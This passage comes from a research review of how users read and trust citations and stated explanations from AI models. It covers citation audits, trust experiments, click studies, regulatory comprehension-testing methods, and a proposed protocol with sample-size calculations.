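| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 4.34 |
| Perplexity | 72.7% | 68.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 4.62 |

On average, 74.5% of citations supported their sentence, and 51.5% of sentences had full support. YouChat lowered the second average considerably, as the other three systems averaged 65%. These systems are now outdated, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants.

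Liu and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.96 between usefulness and the share of supporting citations, and conclude that answers that seem more helpful often have inaccurate citations. But they calculated the correlation from only the four rows of this table, and the usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3 points. It doesn't show that a helpful-looking answer from any one system was more likely to have inaccurate citations. They plausibly explain the pattern by noting that Bing Chat often copied sentences from its sources, which made its citations accurate even when the sentences didn't answer the question.

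*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger dataset of over 12,000 votes from ordinary users who asked their own questions and chose between two anonymous answers. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported its claim. In a statistical model of the votes, the coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, where zero would mean no association.

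Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. The users' votes give no sign that they do, but the evidence is correlational, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. A vote also doesn't show what the user thought a citation meant. Someone could know that half the links were irrelevant and still prefer the answer because it was clearer.

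How often a chatbot cites sources is a poor guide to its accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) audited chatbots' answers about the news. GPT-5 included citations in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources less often (84.7%) but was right more often (93.7%).

### Trust in random and broken citations

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five, which were either relevant web pages or random ones taken from other participants' questions. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

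The researchers found the relevant pages by searching Google for each finished answer, and attached the top results. Even these pages had not influenced the answers, so every citation in the experiment was unfaithful, and nothing on the screen showed this.

According to the abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random. The regression in the paper is less clear. It puts the effect of relevant citations at 0.394 points and subtracts 0.268 if they were random, which leaves

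$$0.394 - 0.268 = 0.126.$$

The standard errors that the paper gives for similar comparisons are about 0.09, so a difference of 0.126 could be chance.

But the gap between relevant and random citations is doubtful. Participants saw only a number after the answer unless they moved the mouse over it to see the web address, which they did for 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. The other 90% looked the same whether the citations were relevant or random. Checking could produce a gap of 0.268 across all answers only if it lowered the ratings of checked answers by nearly three points. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. Ding and colleagues also found no drop in trust in later answers after a check. Their analysis treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, so the gap may mostly reflect chance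 differences between the groups.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) had a much larger sample of 4,927 US adults, who read AI-written search results on topics such as vaccine schedules and gun control. Reference links increased trust just as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. This is the better evidence that people respond to the presence of a citation. But the study measured trust, and a reader can trust an answer more because of a link without having any view on which sentence the linked page supports.

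### How often people open the page

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI at least monthly, and 94.7% said they verify answers some of the time. Reviewing the sources the AI provided was among the most common methods. These self-reports don't seem to match records of what people do.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. When a Google results page had an AI-written summary at the top, people clicked one of the summary's sources in about 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. The researchers counted only the first three sources in each summary and collected the summaries by repeating the searches in April, so they may have missed some clicks, but probably too few to change the overall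 result.

Assistants may differ from search pages. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 students use nine assistants and judge the accuracy of the answers. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Even these rates are low for people asked to judge accuracy, though the sample is tiny.

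The survey and the records don't necessarily conflict, since someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say she sometimes checks. People may also check when they are already suspicious. In the ChatGPT experiment, participants who looked at a web address trusted the answer less, but they could have doubted it before they looked.

Clicks don't measure comprehension either. A user can open a page and misread it, or leave it closed and correctly assume nothing about what it says. No published study appears to test directly whether users understand which statements a citation supports or whether the assistant relied on the cited source.

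The closest study is probably *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), in which people judged whether facts that an AI had extracted from science news articles were correct. About 30% of the facts were wrong. To check them, people had either the original article, the three most relevant passages or a language model's explanation. This tests how well people can check an answer with a source in front of them, but not what they think a citation means when they see one.

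### Three questions about one cited answer

A direct test can be short. Suppose the traveller gets this answer, with one link at the end:

> Your power bank has to go in the cabin. Lithium batteries can catch fire, and the crew can't reach a fire in the hold. The airline has to approve any battery rated above 100 watt-hours. (Source: aviation authority)

The linked page, invented for this example, reads:

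> Lithium batteries are a fire risk. Carry power banks in cabin baggage only.

| Question | Answer key |
|---|---|
| Which sentence of the answer does the page fully support? | The power bank has to go in the cabin. |
| Which claims in the answer does the page leave unsupported? | The crew can't reach a fire in the hold, and the airline has to approve batteries above 100 watt-hours. |
| Would the assistant have given a different verdict without this page: yes, no or can't tell? | Can't tell from the answer and the page. |

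The correct answers to the first two questions come from the cited page. Several judges should compare each claim with the page and rate it as fully supported, partially supported or unsupported, the categories that Liu and colleagues used. The sentence about fires is partially supported, because the page mentions the risk but not the crew. As with questions about an explanation, the instructions should tell people to go only by the text, since "unsupported" doesn't mean "false".

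Someone who assumes that a link at the end covers the whole answer will attribute every claim to the linked page. The researcher should therefore report both how many supported claims people recognised and how many unsupported claims they attributed to the page. The test should also include some answers with an irrelevant link, so that people can't do well by assuming that every citation supports something.

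The third question tests whether people read too much into a citation. A link doesn't show whether the assistant needed the page to give its answer, so "can't tell" is correct even if the researcher knows more. To find out what the assistant would have answered without it, the researcher has to run an experiment. The figures below are invented.

| What the assistant has | Runs in which it says "cabin" |
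|---|---|
| The original page | 20 of 20 |
| No page | 20 of 20 |
| The page, edited to say that power banks may go in a suitcase | 3 of 20 |

The verdict is the same without the page, so the measured answer to the third question is "no". Nothing the user saw could have told her this. If she chose "no", she was guessing or relying on general knowledge of such systems, so she shouldn't get a mark for comprehension.

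The result without the page also doesn't prove that the citation was unfaithful. The assistant changed its verdict in 17 of 20 runs when the page was edited, so it does use the page when it has one, and it could rely on what it learned in training when it doesn't. This is why Wallat and colleagues propose altering the relevant information in a document as a test of faithfulness. If the edited page had made no difference, the researcher would have reason to doubt the citation, although an assistant may also reject a page because it contradicts all its other information.

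An outside researcher may be unable to remove or edit a single page in a commercial assistant's live web search. She can instead give the pages to the same model directly, but the result may not apply to the product.

She also has to decide whether to show the cited page or only link to it. If the passage is on the screen, the first two questions test whether people can compare it with the answer. If there is only a link, as in most products, they also test whether people open it, and many won't. The options should then include "I'd have to open the page", which is the correct answer for anyone who hasn't. A user who doesn't open the link but says that the page supports the whole answer has made the mistake that trust ratings and click counts can't reveal.

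## Running a comprehension test on ordinary users of a deployed assistant

Most participants in the studies so far saw the explanation without having to open it, and the task gave them a reason to read it. A user of a deployed assistant, such as a traveller who is packing, may skim the explanation or never open the panel that contains the reasoning. A laboratory test therefore measures what people can learn from an explanation, which may be much more than users of a product actually learn from it.

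### What laboratory studies leave out

Many participants were students or graduates. Hase and Bansal tested undergraduates, and Levy and colleagues recruited only people with at least a bachelor's degree. Most questions had short, fixed answers. Hong and Roth acknowledge that yes-or-no questions may not reflect real use, where people ask open-ended questions and continue the conversation.

Some of these differences inflate laboratory scores, but others can lower them. Participants usually can't ask what an explanation meant, and they have less reason to pay attention to a topic a researcher chose, such as bowling pins or Boeing jets, than a user has when asking about her own power bank. So subtracting a few points from laboratory scores can't correct for the move to a product.

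### Predicting an open-ended answer

A reader may be able to predict some of what a long answer will contain, even if she can't predict its exact wording. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* to extend the precision measure of Chen and colleagues beyond yes-or-no questions. They had GPT-4 Turbo summarise news articles and give medical advice, and explain how it did so. The model then split each explanation into small units of information.

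For the news, a unit might be "the key event". Student annotators checked whether a new article contained each unit, and whether the model's summary of that article included it. For the medical advice, some units were details about the patient, such as frequent sneezing, and others were suggestions. If a new question mentioned all the patient details, the annotators checked whether the new answer repeated the suggestions. In both tasks,

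$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{expected units that appear in the new answer}}{\text{expected units}}.$$

Precision for the news summaries was 0.81 when the explanation came before the summary and 0.89 when it came after. For medical advice, it was 0.51 and 0.59. The medical figures are less reliable because GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of those explanations correctly, compared with 96% of the news explanations.

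The annotators, however, ticked off units with the new answer in front of them, so they didn't predict anything. There was also no comparison without the explanation, and almost anyone would expect a news summary to include the key event. The difference between the tasks may come partly from the prompts, which instructed the model to keep its explanations of summaries general and to base the medical ones on the patient's details.

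Another difficulty is that the measure assumes the advice will stay the same whenever a second question contains every detail of the first, even if a sensible reader would expect an added detail to change it. In one of Limpijankit and colleagues' examples, a man who sometimes gets chest pain during exercise might be told to warm up properly and train less hard. If he adds that he has just started taking a supplement with a lot of caffeine, the model might tell him to stop taking it.

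Researchers can turn this method into a prediction test by showing users a list of statements before they see the assistant's answer. If the follow-up is "How should I pack my camera?", the list might include:

- spare batteries go in the cabin
- the camera itself can go in a suitcase
- the airline has to approve the camera

The user ticks the statements she expects the answer to contain. Some of the listed statements should come from the assistant's real answers, and the others should be plausible statements that the assistant doesn't make. Wrong ticks have to lower the score, because otherwise a user could get full marks by ticking everything.

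### When users can ask about the explanation

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people learn more when they can ask questions. The study recruited 200 people through Prolific, an online panel, to learn how a classifier predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One group read a report containing all the explanations. The other chose questions from a list, such as what would happen if one of the person's attributes changed, and read the replies in a chat window. Both groups predicted outcomes for the same ten people before and after this phase.

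The people who chose their own questions made better predictions at the end. The analysis covered 53 of them and 54 readers of the report, and the published test statistic (a Mann–Whitney $U$ of 998) gives the chance that a random member of the first group outscored a random member of the second, counting ties as half:

$$1 - \frac{998}{53 \times 54} \approx 0.65.$$

If the groups didn't differ, this would be 0.5. The reported p-value of 0.004 appears to be one-sided, but the two-sided value is still only about 0.007. The groups didn't differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the model.

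The study's weak point is that its analysis omits 93 of the 200 people. One filter removed anyone who justified a final prediction with "Work Life Balance", a meaningless attribute that the researchers had added to catch inattentive people. But an attentive person could also believe that this attribute mattered, and the test should have counted that misunderstanding. The report showed everyone in its group how unimportant the attribute was, while people in the chat group learned this only if they asked. The filter could therefore have removed more confused people from the chat group than from the report group, which would exaggerate the chat group's advantage.

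People who asked more questions about single attributes predicted better (a correlation of 0.51). This doesn't show that the questions helped, since people who already understand more may ask better questions. Yet both the best and the worst performers rated explanations of what happens when one attribute changes as the least useful.

The chat window looked like an assistant, but its questions were fixed and separate algorithms answered them. A traveller who types "why?" to a deployed assistant has to think of the question herself, and the reply is another self-explanation, which may be no more faithful than the first. If a test lets people ask freely, each person also reads a different text, so judges have to work out what each conversation implies.

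### Answers that change between runs, versions and users

An assistant may give different answers to the same question. Suppose it says "yes" to the question about the laptop in 80% of runs. Someone who understands it perfectly and always predicts "yes" will match a single run only 80% of the time. Someone who knows about the variation and tries to imitate it, by predicting "yes" 80% of the time, does worse:

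$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68.$$

For a test with $n$ follow-up questions, let $p_i$ be the share of runs in which the assistant gives its most common answer to question $i$. The highest accuracy that anyone can expect against single runs is the average of these shares:

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i.$$

Variation between runs also makes improvements look smaller. Suppose an explanation makes readers five percentage points more likely to predict the more common of two possible answers, and the assistant gives that answer in a proportion $p$ of runs. Readers' accuracy against single runs then rises by only $(2p-1) \times 5$ points, which is three points when $p = 0.8$. Researchers can avoid this loss by scoring predictions against the more common answer, but they should also report the ceiling on single-run accuracy, because a user gets only one run.

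A few runs aren't enough to estimate the ceiling. If an assistant answers "yes" or "no" at random, the true ceiling is 50%, but the more common answer will account for an average of 69% of five runs and 59% of 20 runs. Testers can correct this by using half of the runs to identify the most common answer and the other half to count how often it appears.

A model update during the study can make the answer key wrong. The company can prevent this by keeping one version running throughout. An outside researcher may have to collect the answers over a few days and repeat some of the questions at the end to check for changes. Either way, the result applies only to that version and to the way the product displayed its reasoning at the time.

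Personal context is harder to deal with. If the traveller told the assistant last week which airline she was flying with, it may answer her differently than it would answer someone with a new account. If the answer key comes from a new account, she could lose marks for correctly predicting what the assistant would tell her. The simplest solution is to give every participant the same context, show it on the screen, and include it whenever the assistant answers a follow-up. This makes the scoring fair, but it doesn't show how well people understand an assistant that uses what they have told it before.

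### How regulators test consumer information

Medicine labels have a similar problem, since people read them at home without an expert. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes requires companies to test whether people understand a nonprescription medicine's label. FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) describes the method. The company first identifies the messages that matter most to people's health, such as the dose or who shouldn't take the drug. Before the study, it sets a target comprehension rate for each message, based on the clinical consequences of a misunderstanding. The label succeeds only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above the target.

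A 90% threshold requires more than 90% of participants to answer correctly when the lower end of the confidence interval has to reach it. In a study of a label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, 641 of 710 people (90.3%) understood that they should call 911 immediately. The lower end of the interval was 87.9%, so FDA recorded that the message had missed its 90% threshold. With that many people, about 92% would have had to answer correctly. *Label comprehension study for a proposed over-the-counter progestin-only pill* (2025) also describes a 90% threshold, for 14 messages on a contraceptive's label. A company testing an assistant shouldn't simply copy that number. It might set a high target for how many users understand where the power bank has to go, and no target for how many understand the reason.

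These studies have no control group, so some people may have known to call 911 before they saw the label. This hardly matters for a safety check, because the aim is for enough people to know what to do, but a test of what people learn from an assistant's stated basis would need a control group.

The FDA's advice on writing questions applies to both kinds of study. After a question with two possible answers, the interviewer should ask "Why did you say that?", since half of those who guess will be right. The guidance also warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as an option, because people who don't know the answer choose it because it seems responsible. Travellers who don't know the answer would choose "check with the airline" for the same reason.

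*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports an experiment on explanations of algorithms. The 8,860 adult participants imagined that they had applied for a credit card and had to accept or challenge decisions that an algorithm had helped make. A control group saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm. Others saw the factors it had used and how important each was, and some of them also saw its exact decision rule. The table leaves out a fourth group, which saw a shorter explanation.

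| | Available data | Factors and importance | Factors, importance and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the most important factor | 67% | 83% | 85% |
| Felt confident about challenging decisions | 72% | 76% | 76% |
| Challenged a decision based on wrong data | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged a decision that relied too much on one factor | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged a decision that ignored relevant facts | 51% | 36% | 31% |

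The fuller explanations taught people which factors the algorithm gave weight to, but made them less likely to notice that its logic was poor. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the logic checked whether the algorithm had followed it rather than whether it made sense, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this. The experiment also exaggerates how often the problem would arise, because three of the five decisions were wrong, and all groups did about equally well on the two that were right. Decisions counted as wrong partly because they differed from the researchers' own predictions of whether the applicant would miss a payment.

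In another online experiment by the FCA, people poorly understood the annual percentage rate, a standard measure of the cost of credit, but many still used it to decide which product cost less in total. An assistant's users could likewise rely on a stated basis without understanding it.

According to Belton and colleagues, FCA rules already require firms, where appropriate, to test and monitor what they tell consumers. Their paper sets no expectations for explaining AI, but it gives companies a good reason to include some wrong answers in a test, especially if they want to claim that their explanations help users catch mistakes.

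### A protocol for a deployed assistant

The following protocol combines parts of these designs. It is a proposal, not an established method.

1. Ask users for permission to study their conversations, and draw a random sample from those who agree. Add extra conversations on subjects where a misunderstanding could be costly. Remove personal details, and check whether people who agreed use the assistant for the same things as everyone else.
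2. Fix the model version and settings, including whether the assistant can search the web. Save each answer together with its stated basis, exactly as the product shows it.
3. Choose follow-up questions, preferably ones that users really asked next. Run each of them at least 20 times with the original conversation as context, and record the most common answer and the ceiling. Language models can help to flag questions that are too easy to guess.
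4. Write questions about the text, including some that it leaves open, and prediction questions. Have several judges decide what each explanation implies before they see the assistant's answers to the follow-ups. Try everything out on a few people, including weak readers.
5. For each answer, write an unfaithful basis that supports the same answer but implies the wrong prediction for some of the follow-ups. Match it with the real one for length and fluency.
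6. Recruit users of the assistant who didn't supply the conversations. Measure their reading skill and subject knowledge and ask about their first language. Then assign them at random to see the answer only, the answer with its stated basis, or the answer with the unfaithful basis.
7. Ask them to rate their understanding, predict the answers to the follow-ups and answer the questions about the text. Score the text and the predictions separately.
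8. Tell those who saw an unfaithful basis which parts were false, and give them the correct information.

Researchers should show an unfaithful basis for an answer only to recruited participants who are reading other people's conversations. A user who saw a false basis for an answer to her own question might act on it before anyone corrected her.

In the last stage, the researchers report results for each group of readers as well as the average. Suppose 95% of strong readers and 55% of weak readers understand an explanation. If a quarter of users are weak readers, the average is 85%, which is high enough that the company could easily overlook the people who need a clearer text.

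The FDA recommends a short literacy test, because years of schooling don't reliably predict how well someone reads. It also suggests that a trained interviewer can read the questions aloud, since a person who understood the label might otherwise fail because the question was hard to read. For people who use the assistant in a second language, the questions should be available in their first language, but the explanation should stay in the language the product would use.

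A few questions about air travel at the start would identify people who already know the rules. These people may predict the assistant's answers well in all three groups, which could hide a benefit to people who don't know the rules. The researchers should choose which subgroups to compare before they see the data, because with enough subgroups, at least one will probably show a difference by chance.

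### Offering an explanation and reading it

This protocol shows people the stated basis on the screen, but a product may hide it in a collapsed panel. Researchers can add a group that sees the answer with the panel closed, and record who opens it. Comparing everyone in this group, whether or not they opened the panel, with the answer-only group gives the effect of offering the stated basis.

Comparing users who opened the panel with those who didn't doesn't reliably show whether the panel helped, because they weren't assigned at random. Those who opened it may be more careful, or may already doubt the answer. If they predict 75% of follow-ups correctly and everyone else predicts 60%, some or all of the gap could have existed before they read the panel.

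A better estimate divides the effect of the offer by the share of people who took it up:

$$\text{effect of opening} = \frac{\text{accuracy when offered} - \text{accuracy when not offered}}{\text{share who opened it}}.$$

For example, if offering the panel raises accuracy from 61.4% to 61.9% and a quarter of people open it, the estimated effect on those who opened it is 0.5 / 0.25, or two percentage points. This assumes that the panel has no effect on people who leave it closed. That is plausible for predictions but less so for trust, since a label such as "Thinking" might make an answer seem more careful. People may also open the panel without reading it, so people in this group should also answer the questions about the text.

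Everyone assigned to a group has to stay in the analysis, including those who ignore the panel. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) describes a similar approach in a credit experiment, where researchers analysed everyone who had seen an explanation and counted missing answers as wrong. This prevents an explanation from looking better just because the people it confused gave up.

### How many people the test needs

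The earlier estimate of 9,200 predictions for detecting a two-point gain comes from a standard formula. For accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ in two separate groups, the number of independent judgements per group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For the rise from 0.614 to 0.634 in Hong and Roth's study, this gives

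$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.237 + 0.232)}{0.020^2} \approx 9{,}200.$$

Judgements by the same person aren't independent, however. If each person makes $m$ judgements and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two of them, the required number is multiplied by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 25 judgements per person and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 2.2. The table applies this to three possible gains, all from a starting accuracy of 61.4%.

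| Gain in accuracy | Independent judgements per group | Judgements per group with clustering | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,200 | 20,200 | 810 |
| 5 points | 1,440 | 3,200 | 130 |
| 10 points | 350 | 760 | 30 |

A company should therefore decide in advance the smallest gain that would matter to it. The FCA's researchers chose five points after consulting policy and academic specialists. They planned for 2,215 people per group, with a stricter significance level because they were comparing three explanations with the control. The numbers in the table are for one comparison among all users. To report a separate result for weak readers, the company needs to include enough of them in the test.

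Recruiting more people doesn't make up for using too few conversations. If 810 people all see the same five explanations, the result may be precise for those five but a poor estimate for the assistant as a whole. Different people should see different conversations, and the analysis has to allow for clustering by conversation as well as by person.

A test needs far more judgements when the explanation is in a closed panel. If reading the explanation adds two points but only one user in ten opens the panel, offering it adds 0.2 points, and detecting that would take about 930,000 independent judgements per group. It is more practical to measure the benefit of reading with the text on the screen, take the share of users who open the panel from the product's own records, and multiply the two. The result is only a rough estimate, because people who choose to open a panel may learn more from it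 than people who had to read it for a study.
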